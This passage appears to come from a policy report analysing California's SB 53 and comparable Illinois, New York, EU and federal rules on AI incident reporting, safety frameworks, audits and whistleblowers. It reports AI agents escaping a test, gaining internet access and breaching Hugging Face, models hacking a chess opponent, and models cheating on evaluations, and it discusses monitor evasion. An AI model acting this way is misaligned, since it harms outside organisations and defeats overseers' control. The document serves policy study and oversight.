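| Catastrophic harm | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion |
| Loss of control | Death, injury or damage to "rights in money or property" | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | Outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
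| Models covered | Any general-purpose model from a covered developer | Only models above 10^26 operations |

OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach under the July version. Its models had escaped its control, and Hugging Face presumably had to pay for the cleanup, which could count as damage to money or property. The deception branch would have been easier to meet without the clause on catastrophic risk. The computing used to train the particular model would not have mattered if OpenAI had trained at least one model above the threshold.

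The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes made since July "to address opposition concerns", including narrowing certain categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". Legislators also knew about this type of danger. SB 53's findings mention AI-enabled hacking and loss of control, and the September analysis cites a study in which models that were losing at chess tried to hack their opponent.

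SB 1047 had gone further a year earlier. It would have required a report to the attorney general within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. This included incidents in which a model raised that risk by acting autonomously, without a user's request.

Technology explains part of the problem. Both versions of SB 53 exclude deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit. That made sense when such tests stayed inside the laboratory, because developers would otherwise have had to report every test that succeeded in eliciting deception. By 2026, a running test could damage another company's systems, and the exclusion gave people a reason to think the whole episode was exempt from reporting. Progress in algorithms has also made the compute condition less reliable.

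But bargaining was the main cause. In the summer of 2025, legislators added or tightened the conditions that most clearly kept the breach outside SB 53. The earlier wording would have worked better for the same technology, so this is a poor example of technical obsolescence, but it does show that a compromise can make a rule more vulnerable to later changes. Few people would have noticed the difference between the two definitions in 2025, because hardly any incidents met one but not the other. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the thresholds for a report when SB 53 passed.

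### How Wiener, Newsom, OpenAI and the attorney general responded

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED soon after the breach that he still thought SB 53 was strong, and that he had worked with the governor on a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign. He later told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible given its wider definition, but the models would still have had to exceed its compute and cost thresholds, and the state would have had to show an increased risk of critical harm.

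Newsom's office replied to criticism of the veto by pointing to SB 53, which a spokesperson said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Office of Emergency Services said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that favors stronger rules, quotes Newsom himself saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". He later started work on stricter rules with an executive order in September 2026 (N-9-26).

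On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure of hacks by AI agents. On August 21, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53, asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

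*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura said the duties OpenAI requested would cost smaller developers more than established ones, which could protect OpenAI from competition, but that the protections might still be necessary. SB 53's reporting duty already applies to frontier developers of any size, so legislators would have to decide whether to limit a monitoring duty to large ones.

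Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September without needing an amendment, and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the start of October, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A subpoena can force a company to give far more detail than SB 53's short report. But Bonta could only investigate an incident he knew about, and he learned of this one because Hugging Face noticed the attack and OpenAI chose to disclose its part.

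Voluntary disclosure also lets the company control what outsiders learn. METR and Redwood Research examined the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

### Reporting unauthorized access

A simpler trigger would require a report whenever a developer's model gains unauthorized access to someone else's computer system. The developer would not have to decide whether the model was deceptive or how close the event came to catastrophe. Security testing would not count if the system's owner had agreed to it. The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify, as would the Medicare breach and the German website incident if OpenAI's agents gained access without permission.

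This trigger depends less on how AI systems work. It would apply to a single chatbot, a swarm of agents or some future design, whether or not the model has been released. It is mainly limited by the assumption that the incidents worth reporting involve computer intrusions. That would leave out help with a biological weapon, so a legislature would have to add the trigger to the existing definition rather than replace it. Restoring the July 2025 wording on model weights would also cover intrusions into the developer's own systems.

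The drawback is more reports. By September 30, OpenAI had sent notices about misaligned activity to 100 outside organizations, according to Duball. That is about ten a week since its first disclosure in July, though many notices presumably concerned older events. If five developers reported at the same rate, California would receive about 50 reports a week.

That estimate is probably too high. Some of OpenAI's notices concerned possible disruption to a website or other negative effects, not a security breach. A single report could also cover an incident that affected several organizations, as the Hugging Face attack did. But the number would rise sharply if developers also had to report attacks by customers. Criminals who use a chatbot to break into companies are a real concern, but police and security agencies already deal with hacking by people, so the new duty could cover only access that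 no user had instructed the model to obtain.

Reading even a few reports a week takes expertise. In June, OpenAI's own staff looked at evidence of the agents' message board and decided the evaluation could continue. A state official with a two-sentence summary might well have made the same mistake. Ziosi and colleagues say California has to decide early how to sort incident information, and also needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

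Near misses would be the hardest to handle. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, so a separate report on each attempt would make the important ones hard to find. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent matters and would let companies combine and anonymize them. They also suggest a simple notice first and the details later when a full report would interfere with the response to an incident.

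California could combine these ideas by requiring a short notice within 72 hours of unauthorized access to an outside system, and a fuller account once the developer has contained the incident. A quarterly summary could cover failed attempts and escapes that affected only the developer, except escapes that gave a model internet access. OpenAI's agents had internet access by late May, so a prompt notice would have given officials about six weeks to ask questions before the attack on Hugging Face.

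## Published safety frameworks and the audits that check them

SB 53 requires large frontier developers not only to report incidents after they happen but also to plan ahead by publishing a safety framework and following it. Each company writes the technical content of its own framework, so the requirement should survive most changes in AI. Critics reply that it survives because it requires so little, and two disputes over OpenAI's models and a policy change at Anthropic lend some support to this criticism.

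### Ten topics and a deadline for changes

The statute, as reproduced by AGORA, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten topics. OpenAI describes its approach in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 and also uses for the EU's Code of Practice.

| What the framework must describe | OpenAI's answer |
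|---|---|
| Use of standards and industry best practices | Draws on ISO 42001 and a US government risk management framework, among others |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but none yet for harmful manipulation |
| Safeguards based on the assessments | "Appropriate" measures, tailored to the model and its release |
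| Review before release or extensive internal use | A written justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Use of third parties | OpenAI "may solicit" input from outside experts |
| Updates to the framework | An assessment at least every 12 months |
| Security of unreleased model weights | Encryption, monitoring and limits on access |
| Response to critical safety incidents | A separate internal response plan |
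| Internal governance | Legal reviews and oversight by a board committee |
| Risks from internal use, including models that evade oversight | The framework covers internal models "in some cases" |

The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The change can apparently take effect before publication, so a company could loosen a safeguard, release a model the same week and publish its justification weeks later.

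A developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Every report must include basic facts, such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments they made under their framework, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put this information in a system card, the long technical document that companies already publish with most major models.

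Developers don't have to publish reports on models they use only internally. Large developers instead send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

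The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their framework. It exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Only the attorney general can sue, and a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A company that fails to comply with its own framework faces the same fine, and the good-faith exemption doesn't cover this failure.

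### Where the duty still depends on technology

None of the ten topics mentions chatbots, benchmarks or training methods. OpenAI's framework adds detail that legislators would probably not have written. It treats the result of a one-time capability test as a lower bound, because better tools and prompts may draw out more ability. It also compares the help a novice could get in making a known biological or chemical weapon with the tools available in 2021, so the standard doesn't loosen as ordinary chatbots improve. If either choice turns out badly, OpenAI can change it without waiting for the California legislature to act.

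The list also covered at least one development before it happened. Its last topic is models that circumvent oversight during internal use, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in internal tests at the time.

The trigger for transparency reports is less durable, because companies now improve models in small steps and through new reasoning modes. SB 53 lets each developer explain in its framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 models. The new version scored 84.6 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations after "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

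In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, asked Google about those evaluations. Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had carried out further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, the public used a new frontier model for seven days while the only published evaluation covered its predecessor.

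### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous safeguard

The first public dispute about SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this was the first model it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's plan for severe risks. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but was "activating the associated safeguards."

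Those safeguards include protection against misalignment when a company uses a model internally at scale. This protection is meant to catch a model that deceives people, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without it and so broke its own framework, which SB 53 had made binding.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. Its tests had not found this ability in the model, but OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies.

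The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler agreed with Calvin.

OpenAI's position looks weaker because it explained the extra condition in the safety report for the model it was releasing, when it could have amended the framework first. SB 53 has no good-faith exemption for breaking a framework, so a sincere misreading would not be a complete defense, and OpenAI would have to persuade a court that its reading was right.

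A claim that OpenAI made false statements would be harder to win. Gallagher notes that OpenAI announced the associated safeguards in the safety report's introduction but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Disclosing this doubt in the same report would help OpenAI argue that it acted in good faith.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The argument resumed in July, when Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards before the Hugging Face breach.

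SB 53 applied to the new model without difficulty. The problem was in OpenAI's framework, which, as OpenAI read it, made a safeguard depend on an ability that nobody could measure well. Technical content can still go out of date when the law leaves it to the developer, but the company can revise its framework faster than a legislature could revise the law.

### Astra and the missing risk tiers

OpenAI's designated framework under SB 53 is its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. The company still uses its Preparedness Framework for its own purposes, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on a legal compute threshold, so it can cover efficient models trained with too little compute to fall under SB 53.

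In the newer document, OpenAI commits to estimating risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". For loss of control, a Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks but falls short of expert humans, and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and its monitors cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI says these tiers, apart from the parts on AI self-improvement, "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially".

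Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project alleged at least three violations in the year in its second complaint, because OpenAI had assigned no published risk tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation of our approach" and said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations.

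OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides evidence about loss of control, with long sections on alignment and on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning, including tests of whether it can evade a monitor. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no loss-of-control category, so it would not produce an overall rating for that risk.

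Whether OpenAI broke the law depends partly on what it did internally. SB 53 requires a summary of the results of assessments made under the framework, in which OpenAI states that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. If the company gave Astra a tier and left it out of the system card, the report looks incomplete. If it never assigned one, it can say that doing so was not yet "appropriate and practicable". The framework also contains no express promise to publish a tier for each model. The Midas Project has found a real gap, but the wording gives OpenAI more leeway than it had in February.

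Publishing the tiers might not have changed much either. Forlini writes that OpenAI has committed to different safeguards for each tier, but the tables in the framework only describe what a model can do at each tier and specify no safeguards. A reader who learned that Astra was in Tier 2 for loss of control would still not know what OpenAI had to do about it.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

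Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was once the strictest of the companies' voluntary plans. It committed Anthropic to put specified safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a specified level of capability. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to pausing if it cannot meet its safety thresholds.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure. Jared Kaplan told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher quotes both and takes their statements as confirming Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht's 2024 prediction that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

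Neither explanation is that pausing had become technically pointless. Competition weakened the commitment, much as bargaining narrowed SB 53's definition of an incident.

SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping the pause. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, and the Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. According to Gallagher, the compliance framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The 30-day rule applies to the document that serves as a company's legal framework, so it probably did not require Anthropic to justify dropping the pause. People at Anthropic still explained the decision publicly.

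Calvin criticized both the new policy and the compliance document, which he said had no binding provisions on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defended both as necessary for flexibility and said Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

OpenAI and Anthropic both now keep a separate document for legal purposes, and in each case more of the detailed commitments are in the voluntary one. The law seems to reward this arrangement, because a company can be fined for breaking a firm promise in its legal framework but faces little risk from a vague one.

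Making the original pause legally binding might have made companies' tests of their own models less reliable. Karnofsky described pressure to find that models lacked dangerous abilities even when breaking the policy carried no fine. A company with a legal duty to pause would have even more reason to underestimate those abilities, unless someone else measured them.

### Does the duty last because it demands little?

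Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, calls SB 53 a low floor. He says a company must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and follow it until it changes the plan. A rule like that can hardly go out of date, but on this view its durability is unimpressive because, like a law requiring every company to have a mission statement, it requires so little.

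Research on symbolic compliance gives the objection some support. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the idea in a 1992 study of how American employers responded to civil rights law. The law was unclear about what compliance required, so employers created equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures that showed attention to the law whether or not they changed how workers were treated. In later work, Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking how well they worked. A court or auditor could make the same mistake with a well-written safety framework.

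The evidence from AI companies is less direct. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. Guidelines, toolkits and documentation had become more common, but many practitioners still lacked the training and organizational support to use them well. Deng and colleagues want regulation to favor "substantive accountability over procedural compliance".

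One would expect that pattern if companies were adopting documents faster than they changed their practices. But 106 of the studies used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review covers fairness, privacy and many other subjects besides catastrophic risk. It can't show whether a published framework makes a frontier model safer. A duty to plan can change behavior even when the company writes the plan, as American pollution-planning laws did for some years.

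Defenders of SB 53 can point out that it makes commitments enforceable. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. The company said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. No law then required xAI to follow its framework. If a large developer did the same today with a model above the compute threshold, the attorney general could sue.

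The fine is small, though. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. Bad publicity or a long investigation would probably cost a developer more than the fine.

Another defense of the law is that it makes changes visible. The Midas Project could build its case against OpenAI by comparing public documents. SB 53 is only partly responsible for this, because several developers published their plans before any law required it, but a company can no longer quietly stop publishing. The benefit is also limited to the framework a company publishes to comply with the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework as Astra approached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. That revision may matter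 more than anything in the Frontier Governance Framework, but SB 53 would not require OpenAI to justify it.

Ziosi and colleagues defend the approach as a way to gather evidence that the state can use in later laws. This requires informative disclosures, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks they mostly aren't informative. She argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

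Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make early. But SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to set minimum content or reject a framework for having too little detail. New York's new office will be better able to ask for more detail because it can write detailed rules.

The reply about enforcement is the most persuasive of these, but it depends on what the company has written. The attorney general could enforce xAI's 50 percent threshold much more easily than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. Frameworks with specific commitments will need more frequent revision, but that is a reasonable tradeoff for being able to tell when a company has broken them.

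### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois will require someone other than the developer to check compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. An earlier version of California's SB 53, as summarized by the bill-tracking service LegiPlex, required annual audits by independent third parties, but the law that Newsom signed does not.

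From January 1, 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the Illinois act each year, according to Latham & Watkins. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois Senate Democrats explain that developers must publish the audit reports in redacted form. The act also sets rules for the auditor's access and for record-keeping, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

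The act requires a large developer to implement its own framework, so much of the auditor's work will be comparing the company's conduct with that document. OpenAI's current framework shows how much this comparison could establish.

| Commitment in OpenAI's framework | What an auditor could find out |
|---|---|
| Assess the framework at least every 12 months | Whether the assessment took place |
| Publish material changes and the reasons within 30 days | Whether OpenAI met the deadline and left out any changes |
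| Decide every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models | Whether it made the decision, and on what grounds |
| Record why a model's remaining risk is acceptable | Whether the record exists, though judging the reasoning takes technical expertise |
| Apply "appropriate" safeguards | Very little, unless something else defines "appropriate" |

An auditor with access to internal records could have settled part of the Astra dispute by checking whether OpenAI had assigned the model any risk tiers. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would have been harder to settle, because the two sides disagreed about what the framework meant. A yearly audit might also have come months after the release, when newer models had replaced the one released.

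This kind of audit keeps pace with technology fairly well. If a developer replaces its tests for chatbots with tests for groups of agents, the auditor checks the new ones, and Illinois doesn't have to amend its law. But if the developer weakens its framework, the auditor has to accept that too. Gallagher thinks Anthropic designed its compliance framework to be easy to pass, and therefore expects that an auditor would probably find that the company had followed it.

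Gallagher proposes that someone other than the companies write the standards, as in accounting. An independent board writes American accounting rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and auditors apply them to companies that had no final say over the text. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop the technical methods.

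Accountants agree much more closely on how to count revenue than AI researchers do on how to measure deception. Cotra's complaint that the science is immature therefore applies to independent standards as well as company frameworks. A board that fixed its methods in 2027 might repeat the problems of China's question banks, although it could revise those methods more easily than a legislature could.

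Illinois could improve its audits without waiting for agreed standards by having auditors list every commitment too vague to check. OpenAI's list would presumably include its commitment to "appropriate" safeguards. Auditors could compile these lists without knowing which safeguards are best, and publishing the lists would put some pressure on companies to write clearer frameworks.

### What METR could learn about Anthropic's models

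Outside reviewers can also check whether a company is right that its models are safe, which is harder than checking whether it followed its own rules. METR has done this several times for Anthropic, which publishes long risk reports in addition to its legal framework. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development, and concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support it (METR, 2026).

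In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different claim. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks this argument into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

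METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But the reviewers thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also came to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

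The review shows that outsiders can test whether an argument supports its conclusion, and can notice when a public report gives a better impression than the internal one. The reviewers were much less able to check the underlying facts. Jurkovic and colleagues, who described their review as "relatively lightweight", worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not have found an incident that Anthropic's staff had missed or left out. Their reassurance will also become outdated as the models improve, because it rested on what the models could not yet do.

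Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Still, a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish may hesitate to be harsh, and readers can't easily tell whether that happened.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, including a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It also thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A framework depends on this kind of judgment, and METR could not be more definite even with high access. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for the automation of AI research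 since its previous risk report, so the measure was changing along with the models.

METR had better access and could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the group had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, since publishing a better training method could increase the danger. But much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and readers who can't see it have to trust METR's.

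Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy safety measures that work, and independent scientists could form their own opinions. An evaluator who was too friendly to the company would also be easier to spot. If a company redacts the evidence in an Illinois audit report and leaves only the verdict, the public will have little means of judging the auditor.

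If a framework requires the developer to write a justification before releasing a model, an Illinois auditor can confirm that the developer wrote one. The auditor may never assess whether the justification is adequate, which is the question METR found hardest. Anthropic's August report might well pass that check, even though METR considered it far from adequate for ruling out misalignment.

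## Whistleblower protections

Incident reports, safety frameworks and audits depend largely on what a developer notices and writes down. Employees can tell officials what the company has left out, if they are able to take the risk. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, which put nearly $2 million of equity in doubt (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them. Those laws mostly protect people who report violations, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories were legal.

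### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 addresses that complaint for some employees. The California Legislature's *SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models* bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, and from using policies or contracts to prevent those disclosures. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act.

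SB 53 protects covered employees who disclose a catastrophic risk or report a violation of the act, however small the danger from the violation. Sayidali and colleagues describe the act as protecting safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic, which is true only of the first ground. Because the act requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, a covered employee who learns that the company skipped a promised test can report that. A vaguer framework gives employees less to report because it makes fewer specific commitments.

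The employee can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or the public, so this part of SB 53 would not protect an open letter like the one in 2024. Luskin (2025) adds in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

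Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except those the report accuses.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the developer's action. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. A judge can issue a temporary order against the developer while the case continues, and can require a losing developer to pay the employee's legal fees. Luskin objects that the law does not explicitly provide for back pay or damages and allows arbitration agreements, which can keep a dispute out of court.

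The burden of proof matters because companies seldom admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's burden-of-proof rule would help someone in that position only if the disclosure qualified for protection, and a child-safety concern would rarely amount to a catastrophic risk.

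### Illinois, New York, the EU and Congress

Illinois mostly copied California. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) confirms that California's SB 53 already requires monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors, though Davis Wright Tremaine lists both among the ways Illinois goes further. Illinois does add its emergency management agency to the list of recipients.

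In other respects, Illinois offers less protection than California. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has no equivalent of California's rules on proof, temporary orders or legal fees. It creates no right to sue under the act and does not list retaliation among the violations that carry a fine. Employees would have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act.

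New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but the state's general labor law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues identify New York as the exception among states, which mostly protect only reports of violations. An ordinary engineer may therefore be better protected in New York than in California.

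The EU also relies on a general law, its 2019 whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, provided they learned of the breach through work. Companies with at least 50 workers need an internal channel, must acknowledge a report within seven days and must normally respond within three months. A person can go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But the directive protects only reports of breaches, so it does not cover reports of a danger that the AI Act permits. An engineer employed in San Francisco may also be unable to use it.

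| Law | Who is protected | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The same group | The same, for the Illinois act |
| New York's general labor law | Employees, former employees and many contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
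| EU directive | Anyone who learned of the breach through work | A breach of the AI Act |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not enacted | Current and former employees and contractors | A violation of federal law, a security weakness, or a substantial and specific danger |

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill with five cosponsors in May 2025. It would protect an employee who warned that someone could steal a model, even if no one had yet done so. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and twice their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, which recorded no progress since the bill went to committee.

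In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House-passed defense bill with the Senate committee's version. The stand-alone bill will lapse in January when the new Congress begins.

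### Why model design hardly matters

Whistleblower protections apply when someone reports a concern based on a reasonable belief. The employer may not punish that person, and a court can check compliance by looking at what the employer did. None of this depends on how a model learns or whether it answers questions or acts as an agent. The same rule could cover an engineer who reported a chatbot in 2023 and one who reports a swarm of agents now. Employees can report a danger even if the legislature didn't predict it and there is no agreed test to measure it.

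SB 53's whistleblower section is also less tied to the compute threshold than its reporting duty, because it defines catastrophic risk in terms of any "foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data. Covered employees of a frontier developer can therefore warn about models trained with less compute than the threshold. The Illinois bill lacks this advantage because it uses "frontier model" in both its reporting duty and its whistleblower section. Neither state's whistleblower section protects employees of a company with no model above the threshold.

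The predictions in the definition of catastrophic risk matter less for whistleblower protections, because an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that such a danger exists. Luskin correctly reads this standard as requiring more than a good-faith belief, but the employee does not have to prove that the disaster would have happened.

### An engineer outside the definition

The dispute over SB 53 has mostly been about who counts as a "covered employee". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. The legislature adopted the bill's last major rewrite on September 5, 2025, about a week before passing it. Luskin points out that the definition excludes contractors, consultants, outside auditors and any employee whose work does not directly address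 the risk of critical safety incidents.

Suppose an engineer who maintains a developer's computing clusters sees that agents in a supposedly closed test are sending traffic to the public internet. She tells her manager, who says the test must finish. She then writes to the attorney general, and the company fires her.

She would first have to show that she was a covered employee. Her job is to keep machines available, so the company would say that assessing risk was the safety team's responsibility. She might reply that maintaining the barrier around a test counts as "addressing" risk. No court has settled the point, so she could not have known when she wrote the letter whether she was covered.

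If the court ruled against her, she could turn to section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows that SB 53 preserves that law for employees whom its own protections don't cover. Section 1102.5 has a similar rule on the burden of proof, so she would lose little if she had reported a violation. But because she reported a danger, it might not protect her unless she reasonably believed that the escape broke a law, for instance because the company's published framework promised closed testing.

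Even if she had been covered, she might not have been protected, because she would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that the agents' activity posed a catastrophic risk or violated SB 53. The federal bill would avoid most of this argument because it would cover her whatever her job title and sets no minimum number of deaths.

A narrow definition has some justification, because developers employ many people who know little about catastrophic risk, and a wider rule would bring more mistaken reports and employment disputes. But the reasonable-cause requirement already excludes groundless claims, and job titles are a poor guide to who will see a problem first.

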